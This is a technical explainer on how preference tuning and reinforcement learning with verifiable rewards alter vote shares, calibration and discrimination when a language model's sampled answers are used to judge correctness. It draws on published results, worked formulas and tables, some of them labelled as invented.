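# How preference tuning and reinforcement learning change what agreement among a language model's samples says about correctness

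## Sample agreement, post-training and what makes a signal informative

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so its responses to the same question can differ. Sample agreement is the degree to which independent responses from one model to one question give the same answer. Many systems treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is right, partly because measuring it requires only the model's output, without an answer key or a second model.

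Developers give nearly every model in public use further training, called post-training, after it has learned from raw text. Post-training changes the distribution the samples come from, so samples can agree more often without being right more often.

### Computing agreement

The procedure starts with two choices, the number of samples k and the temperature. Temperature is a number by which the sampler divides the model's raw token scores before it turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1 the samples follow the model's own distribution. Lower settings shift probability towards the likeliest tokens, and at zero the sampler always takes the top one (greedy decoding). Next, a program reduces each response to its answer, which for a multiple-choice question or a maths problem means pulling out the final letter or number. If the extracted answers are $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the vote share is

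$$\frac{1}{k}\,\max_a\,|\{i : a_i = a\}|,$$

the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. That answer is the plurality answer, whether or not it has more than half of the samples.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of voting and called it self-consistency. Wang and colleagues prompted a model to write out its reasoning, drew 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability of the response did not help (74.1%), because those probabilities were similar. They also found that vote share and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K, and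 suggested using vote share to estimate the model's uncertainty. They did no fine-tuning, so the correlation is little evidence about models that have gone through today's post-training.

Developers adopted the suggestion anyway. They now use agreement to route questions between cheap and expensive models, to decide how many more samples to draw, and to abstain when the samples disagree (Ding, 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) named the assumption behind these uses and found support for it across eight datasets. Agreement can also replace an answer key during training, which is called label-free supervision. Wang and colleagues had already proposed fine-tuning on data generated with self-consistency, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*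 (2026) uses the agreement among a small model's samples as the training target for the confidence it states.

When a model is sampled k times on each question, maj@k is the accuracy of the plurality answer, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k samples is correct. The two can differ widely. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 99.5% chance ($1-0.9^{50}$) of producing the right answer at least once in 50 attempts, but the plurality answer will usually be wrong if some wrong answer is much more common. Vote gain is the accuracy of the plurality answer minus the average accuracy of a single sample. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeekMath 7B scores 51.7% on the competition benchmark MATH without voting and 60.9% with a vote over 64 samples, which is a vote gain of about nine points if the first figure is typical of a single sample.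 A question on which all samples agree adds nothing to the vote gain, because voting doesn't change the answer.

Free-text answers need an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two responses into the same semantic cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question. They left that judgement to a small language-inference model, which was right on 92.7% of hand-labelled cases from the trivia set TriviaQA. Semantic entropy is then the entropy over clusters,

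$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x),$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ adds up the probabilities of all responses in cluster c. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Over meanings it is 0.33, and the leading answer's share goes from 0.5 to 0.9. When all samples fall into one cluster the semantic entropy is zero, and the share of questions on which this happens is the single-cluster rate. Token entropy is a different quantity: it averages the uncertainty of the next-token distribution over one response, so it also picks up variation in mere wording.

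Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimated cluster probabilities from sample counts, so the measure can be used on models whose owners hide the token probabilities. They also gave an example of clustering going wrong, in which Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The clustering method put these in separate clusters, so the entropy was high even though the model had answered correctly.

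Vote shares from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the number of samples, the temperature and the number of possible answers. If the top answer has probability 0.95, ten samples are unanimous about 60% of the time, but fifty samples only 8%. Wang and colleagues sampled below temperature 1, whereas Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, so their vote shares estimate the model's own probabilities. On a four-option question, the top answer's vote share cannot fall below a quarter however much the samples disagree, while on a question with a thousand possible answers it can fall nearly to zero.

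### What each training stage optimizes

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting a network's weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss on text, $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the token that came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and intermediate checkpoints.

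Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but trains the model to predict example responses to prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Recent datasets are much larger and mostly machine-generated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

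Preference tuning replaces the example response with a comparison. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. They then fitted a reward model r by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. After that they trained the language model $\pi$ to maximize

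$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the SFT model, with weight $\beta$. (Their main models also had a term for the likelihood of pretraining text.) Correctness affects this objective only as far as labellers notice and prefer it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without a reward model. For a fixed reward the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out what follows. Solve this equation for r and put the result into the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ drops out, since both responses belong to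 the same prompt, and the remaining loss contains only the language model and its starting point:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reports that it performs as well as RLHF or better. DPO is also much simpler to run.

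In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than human judgement scores the model's final answer, and training raises the expected score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under that name as a last stage after SFT and preference tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reruns the OLMo 2 recipe, uses a typical set-up. The trainer samples responses at temperature 1 and scores them with a checker for maths answers or instruction-following constraints. It gives zero to any response that does not finish properly and penalizes distance from a frozen copy of the stage's starting model. A common algorithm for the updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same question.

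Not every developer runs these stages in this order. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO (*Represented but misread*, 2026), and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO altogether. Comparing a base model with its finished chat version therefore measures the combined effect of several stages. Intermediate checkpoints are much more useful for finding out which stage changed the vote shares.

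### Calibration and discrimination

How strongly agreement indicates correctness depends on how wrong answers are distributed. Wang and colleagues argued that several valid lines of reasoning lead to a hard problem's one right answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. When errors do scatter, a high vote share is good evidence that an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and they state that their method does not address errors the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. Repeated errors are not rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that in four of nine audited errors by a DeepSeek model, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer.

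Calibration is the match between vote share and accuracy. In a calibrated model, of the questions with a 70% vote share, 70% have a correct plurality answer. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n questions into bins by vote share, takes the gap between average vote share and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

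smECE, a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE), avoids hard bin edges. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, so a large value can mean that vote shares are too low relative to accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models reasoning step by step on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right even though its vote share was low.

Discrimination is how well agreement ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

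Good calibration and a high AUROC can each exist without the other. If a model has a 75% vote share on every question and is right on 75% of them, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the vote share never varies. Suppose a second model has an AUROC of 0.9. Compressing all its vote shares into the range from 0.9 to 1, without changing their order, leaves the AUROC unchanged but may ruin the calibration. A developer with labelled questions can repair the second model's calibration by mapping each vote share to the accuracy observed at that share, but no such mapping can raise the first model's AUROC.

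A less extreme case, also invented, is closer to what post-training might do. Two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly by vote.

| Invented example | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous questions | 30 | 80 |
| Right when unanimous | 29 (97%) | 68 (85%) |
| Other questions | 70 | 20 |
| Right when not unanimous | 46 (66%) | 7 (35%) |
| AUROC of unanimity as a yes/no signal | 0.67 | 0.71 |

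Someone who accepts only unanimous answers will prefer the base model, because its unanimous answers include one error and the tuned model's include twelve. Yet the tuned model's unanimity is the slightly better signal by AUROC. For a yes/no signal like unanimity, AUROC equals (1 + d)/2, where d is the share of right answers that are unanimous minus the share of wrong answers that are. The base model is unanimous on 29 of 75 right answers and 1 of 25 wrong ones, so d is 0.35. The tuned model is unanimous on 68 of 75 and 12 of 25, so d is 0.43.

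That figure ignores differences in vote share among the non-unanimous questions, which matter more for the base model. It has 70 such questions, some with a 90% share and others with 30%, and the yes/no signal treats them all the same. Each model has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For the base model, 1,104 of these pairs lie wholly among the non-unanimous questions, so the yes/no signal scores them as ties. If the full vote share put three quarters of those pairs in the right order, its AUROC would be 0.82, and with perfect order it would be 0.97. The tuned model can gain little from the full vote share because 816 of its pairs consist of two unanimous questions, which vote share cannot separate. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.74, even if all its other pairs are in the right order.

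Evidence from real models therefore has to show whether post-training inflates agreement, so that vote shares exceed accuracy by more than they did before, and whether it makes agreement less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the invented example, the gap between vote share and accuracy on unanimous questions grows from 3 points to 15, but whether agreement becomes less useful depends on how the base model's other 70 votes are graded.

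## What the training objectives predict about vote shares

The loss or reward used in each training stage determines which distribution over answers scores best. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a large set, so on each one it gives answer A with the same probability q, and answer B otherwise. A is right on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%. Cross-entropy, the loss in pretraining and SFT, is lowest at q = 0.7, where the model's probabilities match these frequencies. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. A is the plurality answer under both objectives and is right 70% of the time, but its vote share is 70% under cross-entropy and 100% under the reward.

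Real training never quite reaches the optimum of its objective, so arguments of this kind yield predictions to test against real models.

### Cross-entropy and calibrated votes

Nakkiran and colleagues base their theory of calibration on a function B that assigns every response to one of a finite set of answer classes. A vote share estimates the total probability of the most likely class. B can be any such function, so the theory covers both final numbers in maths problems and semantic clusters.

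Now suppose that on questions where the top class has probability 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving less probability to every response in the top class whenever its confidence is 0.7. To see how much it would gain, let c be the confidence and a the accuracy on such questions, multiply the probability of each top-class response by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the total is one again. The average loss changes by

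$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\,\tau .$$

The slope of this function at τ = 0 is c − a, so a small reweighting helps whenever confidence (c) and accuracy (a) differ. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best multiplier is about 0.64. It lowers the confidence to exactly 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats (natural-log units) per question.

If confidence equals accuracy at every level, the slope is zero everywhere, and because Δ is convex, no reweighting of this kind can lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model in this position locally loss-optimal, and they prove that local loss-optimality is equivalent to calibration for any model, any choice of B and any distribution of questions. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

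The theorem doesn't address discrimination. Its reweightings treat all questions with the same confidence the same way, so the model from the previous section whose vote share never varies passes the test. The theorem also covers only the top answer's share. Calibration of the whole distribution over answers would require a much larger family of reweightings, too large for a model to learn.

It is a conjecture that pretraining gets a model to this optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already picked up any improvement that is easy to learn. They take the assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and co-authors, who proved a weaker result. If small networks can represent a set of reweightings, then after minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks, applying those reweightings cannot reduce it further. This result is about the best network of a given size, which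 training may not find.

The conjecture also needs an account of which reweightings are easy. A model that writes one token at a time can't lower the probability of every answer that means Paris in one step, so it has to adjust token probabilities from the first token on. Let g be the probability that the response will end in the top class if it continues with a particular next token. The model must multiply that token's probability by $1-g+g\,e^{\tau}$ and rescale. With the multiplier of 0.64, a token that makes the top answer certain is cut to 64% of its original probability before rescaling, and a token that rules the top answer out is not cut. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it has access to g at each step and to the confidence at the start. The difficulty therefore depends on whether the model can estimate, before it starts writing and at each step,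 how likely its response is to end in the top class.

They test this in practice by checking only the starting point. They train a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter) to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. If the adapter learns this easily, the model should be calibrated. The test needs no answer key because the adapter doesn't have to predict the right answer.

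Three predictions follow:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence.
- There is no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, although the theory doesn't rule it out.
- Calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step, because it usually cannot foresee its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

The group's own experiments broadly agree with all three predictions. The last prediction matters a great deal for voting because self-consistency normally uses step-by-step reasoning. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, even for a base model, in the setting where developers rely most on vote shares.

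The argument also depends on which questions the model is asked. Strictly, it applies only to the distribution the model was trained on, and no developer pretrains on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues treat a benchmark as a recognizable part of a large and varied pretraining set. This is plausible for trivia and school maths, but they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

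SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the prediction of calibration also applies to it. But the theorem concerns the loss on new questions, which can rise during many passes over a small dataset even as the training loss falls. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident. Practitioners often keep training them for accuracy after the test loss has begun to rise, whereas they stop pretraining a language model before that point. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens in a linear classifier. If a straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. They suspect that large reasoning models overfit in a similar way during SFT. When they trained for ten epochs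 on 30,000 rephrased maths problems, later checkpoints put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning per question.

### Preference tuning and the raters' margin

RLHF and DPO share the KL-regularized objective from the previous section, with the starting model as the reference. Its optimum, also given there, is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. This is the optimum because the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

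Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this means when raters disagree. Standard reward models assume that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and putting this into the optimum gives

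$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β at 0.1, the tuned model's odds become 1.5 to the 10th power, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98% of the samples. The table shows A's share for other splits with the same reference model.

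| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues trace the effect to the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model towards responses that are likely under the reference model, and it adds a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability across responses. One coefficient, β, scales both terms, so a developer who lowers it to give the reward more influence also shrinks the entropy bonus.

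Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already named the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model almost ignores minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, the tuned model gives all the probability to the majority's choice even when raters split 51–49. The penalty reduces this effect but introduces the preferences of the reference model, which hasn't been aligned with the raters. The bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so more or better preference data would not be enough to remove it. Replacing the KL divergence with other f-divergences doesn't remove it either. Both groups propose changing the entropy term instead.

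These results are about preferences. On a factual question, the effect on calibration depends on why the raters disagree. If each rater independently picks the right answer with probability 0.6, the majority of a large pool is almost always right, so a vote share of 98% is barely too high, if at all. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random noise. They note that when disagreement is noise, overweighting the majority reduces it much as a majority vote does. But raters can also share a mistake, or prefer an answer because it sounds more assured. If the majority is right on only 80% of the questions where raters split 60–40, the tuned model's 98% vote share on those questions is 18 points too high.

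Slocum and colleagues describe a case where the more popular approach fails. For a hard geometry problem, 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometric arguments and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A tuned model may try the classical approach repeatedly. If the model used both approaches equally often before tuning and β is 0.1, fewer than 2% of its samples would use coordinates after tuning. Fifty samples would include a coordinate solution a little more than half the time, but its answer would almost never win a vote if the failed attempts agreed on another.

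The formula applies to whole responses, while a vote counts only answers. An answer's share at the optimum is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\mid a\right],$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might express answer a. If raters care only about style, and every answer comes in the same mix of styles, this expectation is the same for all answers and cancels. The wording then narrows sharply and the vote shares don't move. A 55–45 preference between two synonyms, for example, becomes 88–12 at β = 0.1 without affecting which answer the model gives. A measured loss of diversity in wording is therefore weak evidence about vote shares. Style does affect the vote when it goes together with particular answers, as when raters dislike hedging and the model hedges mostly on one of two candidates.

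### Rewards for verified answers

In RLVR the reward is 1 for a response whose final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward on a question is the total probability of correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that this reward doesn't favor one correct response over another. A model gets the maximum expected reward whether it always writes the same correct solution or spreads its samples evenly over ten correct solutions.

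Sampling settles the matter in favour of concentration. For each question, the GRPO algorithm draws K responses and gives every right one the same positive weight in the update. A solution with probability π turns up Kπ times on average, so the total push it receives is proportional to the probability it already has. Lochab and colleagues show that, for a simple softmax policy, the log of the ratio between two right solutions is expected to change at each step by

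$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

where η is the learning rate and $A^{+}$ the weight on right responses. The likelier solution gains on the other, which widens the gap and speeds up the next step. A solution that has become rare has little chance of recovering. At a probability of 1% it appears in only about 8% of batches of eight, and whenever it is missing it loses probability to the solutions that did appear.

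Lochab and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, of which 3 were correct, over 300 training steps and five random seeds. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the most probable one came to dominate in all five runs. Entropy among the correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum from the first start and 32% from the second. When the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, every run still collapsed onto one of them, but which one varied. One output won three times and the others once each. The researchers compare this to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with more balls of the same colour, so that early chance differences become permanent. The total probability of correct outputs stayed high in every case.

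Dang and colleagues proved a similar result for a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In their version, several arms are equally good and one is bad. Without a KL penalty, and with a small enough step size, both GRPO and the older REINFORCE end up choosing a single good arm with probability one. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good arms in their original proportions. The closed-form optimum does too, since equal rewards multiply the probabilities of all the good arms by the same factor. The penalty may not fully preserve these proportions in practice, because Lochab and colleagues cite an analysis in which RLVR favours solutions that were more likely at the start even with a KL penalty.

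This kind of collapse does not in itself make a vote on final answers misleading for the problem where it occurs. The correct solutions to a maths problem usually end in the same answer, so that answer's vote share is their total probability, however unevenly it is spread among them. When RLVR raises that total, vote share and accuracy rise together. Pass@k can still fall on new problems if the surviving method doesn't work there.

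Vote shares become misleading when training concentrates probability on wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples, one wrong answer in 60% and another in 10%. A reward that multiplies the odds of the right answer by 20 changes these shares to 90%, 9% and 1%. Sharpening, for example by raising each share to the sixth power and rescaling, changes them to 1.5%, 98.5% and almost zero. In both cases the most common answer now has about 90% of the samples or more, and without an answer key nobody can tell which change occurred.

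RLVR doesn't directly reward sharpening of that kind, because on a training question the checker penalizes the popular wrong answer. (Replacing the checker with the model's own majority vote would change this.) The toy policy and the bandit can't show whether RLVR causes it indirectly, because each consists of a single question with its own adjustable probabilities. A language model uses the same weights for all questions, so an update made for one question also changes the answers to others. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, GRPO gives them all zero weight, so any change in that question's vote share comes from what the model learned on other questions. It might have learned better algebra, which would help, or a general tendency to favor its most likely answer, which would raise agreement whether that answer is right or wrong.

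The questions in the opening example, which the model cannot distinguish, give a more definite reason to expect wrong answers to become unanimous. Before training, the model's samples have a calibrated 70–30 split between answers A and B. A earns 0.4 more reward on average than B, so with β at 0.1 the optimum multiplies A's odds by $e^{4}$, about 55, and raises its vote share to 99%. On the 30% of these questions where A is wrong, almost all the samples now agree on the wrong answer. More training on the same reward won't correct this unless the model learns to distinguish the questions. This happens more often on new questions than on training questions, because the model may have memorized the answers to training questions.

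The most direct evidence for this pattern in these papers comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. Dang and colleagues drew 100 samples per GSM8K test question from successive checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. As fine-tuning went on, average accuracy rose, but the questions separated into those the model nearly always got right and those it nearly always got wrong. They attribute this to the model oversampling one guess per question, which moves the question's accuracy towards 1 if the guess is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. Near-zero accuracy alone doesn't prove that the wrong answers became unanimous, because the samples could be scattered over many wrong answers. However, the fraction of distinct answers per question also fell, which supports their explanation.

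### What sharpening does to a vote

A plausible training run would produce the power of six used above. If raters split in the same proportions as the reference model's samples, the odds formula raises that model's odds to the power 1 + 1/β, which is six at β = 0.2. Here is the effect on two questions with two possible answers each.

| | Question with a 0.70 share | Question with a 0.90 share |
|---|---|---|
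| Probability of the leading answer before | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Ten samples unanimous before | 3% | 35% |
| Probability of the leading answer after | 0.994 | 0.999998 |
| Ten samples unanimous after | 94% | almost 100% |

The leading answers and the order of the two questions are unchanged, but the shares are no longer calibrated. If the leading answers to many such questions were right 70% and 90% of the time, they still are, but the shares now exceed accuracy by 29 and 10 points. A developer who could see the exact probabilities could still separate likely correct answers from likely wrong ones as well as before, and could use labelled questions to restore calibration.

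A developer with ten samples can do neither, because both questions nearly always get unanimous answers. Before sharpening, the 0.90 question received the higher vote share in a ten-sample vote with probability 0.87, counting ties as half. After sharpening, that probability is 0.53, close to chance. It rises slowly with more samples, to 0.73 with 100 and about 0.98 with 500. Measured discrimination can therefore fall even when sharpening preserves the underlying order, by an amount that depends on the number of samples. Voting also adds less, because a single sample now returns the leading answer to the harder question 99.4% of the time, up from 70%.

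Sharpening is guaranteed to preserve the order of questions by vote share only when each question has two answers. With more answers, the effect depends on the leader's distance from the runner-up. Suppose one question has shares of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another has a leader at 0.40 and twelve other answers at 0.05 each. The first question's leader starts with the higher share, but after raising all shares to the sixth power and rescaling them to sum to one, it has 0.53 and the other leader has 0.9999. This reversal could improve or damage discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. The new order is better if wrong answers tend to scatter and a close runner-up is a sign of error.

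Sharpening can even replace the plurality answer if it acts on whole responses rather than on answers. Suppose six different lines of reasoning lead to answer A, each with probability 0.10, and a single line leads to B with probability 0.40. A wins the vote with 60%. Raising each response's probability to the sixth power and renormalising gives B 99.9%. Slocum and colleagues stress that a temperature applied to whole sequences keeps them in order of probability, unlike the usual token-by-token temperature, but this example shows that the order of the answers can still change. Self-consistency is especially vulnerable to such changes because it works by adding up many routes to the same answer.

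A reward can also change which answer is most common, rather than enlarge the existing majority. If the reference model gives A in 30% of its samples but 60% of raters prefer it, tuning with β at 0.1 raises A's share to 96%. If the raters were right, agreement and accuracy both rise. If they preferred a mistake because it sounded better, the tuned model gives that wrong answer almost unanimously, although a majority vote over the reference model's samples would have rejected it.

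## Vote shares and answer diversity during reinforcement learning on checkable problems

RLVR makes vote shares misleading if it raises agreement on questions the model still gets wrong, as well as on those it learns to answer. Most of the research addresses this only indirectly, through pass@k and maj@k.

### Right answers that start to win votes

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found the same pattern in two small Qwen models. They drew 256 samples per question on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, before and after RLVR.

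| Model | Single sample | maj@256 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before | 60.6% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after | 74.2% | 80.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 54.9% | 76.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 63.6% | 79.5% | 95.8% |

Before training, the smaller model found the right answer at least once on 486 of the 500 questions, but that answer won the vote on only 360. After training, those counts were 485 and 404, so the right answer won the vote on 44 more questions even though the model found it on almost the same number.

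The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty. On 78 questions, between a quarter and a half of the base model's samples were right. After training, more than half were right on 65 of these, which guarantees that the right answer wins a vote. Of the hard questions, where only one to four of the 256 samples had been right, most stayed in that range and about one in six had no right samples after training.

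So RLVR improved the vote's accuracy, but the vote's advantage over a single sample fell from 11.4 points to 6.6. The trained model's plurality answer was still wrong on the other 96 questions, and neither metric shows whether those wrong answers had 30% of the samples or 95%.

### Pass@k at large sampling budgets

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue et al. (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but that the base models overtake them when each gets many attempts. They concluded that RLVR doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve.

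Other groups have reproduced the crossing. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), a GRPO-trained model leads its base model on GSM8K by 78.7% to 63.8% with eight samples. It trails slightly with 64 samples (86.8% to 87.7%) and by three points with 128. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a milder version in formal theorem proving, where GRPO gives large gains up to pass@16 that then shrink. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for about 20 epochs and got these results with GRPO:

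| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The curves cross before k = 8 on MATH-500 and at about k = 16 on AIME 2025, which is much harder. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the final gap there is two problems.

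*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, because an average score can change little while the set of solved questions changes a lot. It drew up to 8,192 samples per maths question and counted the questions that only the RLVR model ever solved and those that only its starting model ever solved. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with an unusually long reinforcement learning run, gained 48 questions and lost 175, while both models solved 2,388. Losses exceeded gains for every model tested, but the margin was often small. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23. That difference could easily be chance, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may be solved in one run and not in another.

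Defenders of RLVR have several answers to Yue and co-authors, one of which is that the training runs were too short. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides of the debate and cites ProRL as leading evidence for this answer. ProRL's developers trained for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and reported solutions that they could not get by sampling the starting model. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, partly confirm these results. On three families of puzzles, ProRL still led its starting model at the largest number of attempts they tried. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of questions in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with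 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but only 30% against 40% after 1,024 attempts. Long training can make new questions solvable, but in these tests it lost more questions than it gained.

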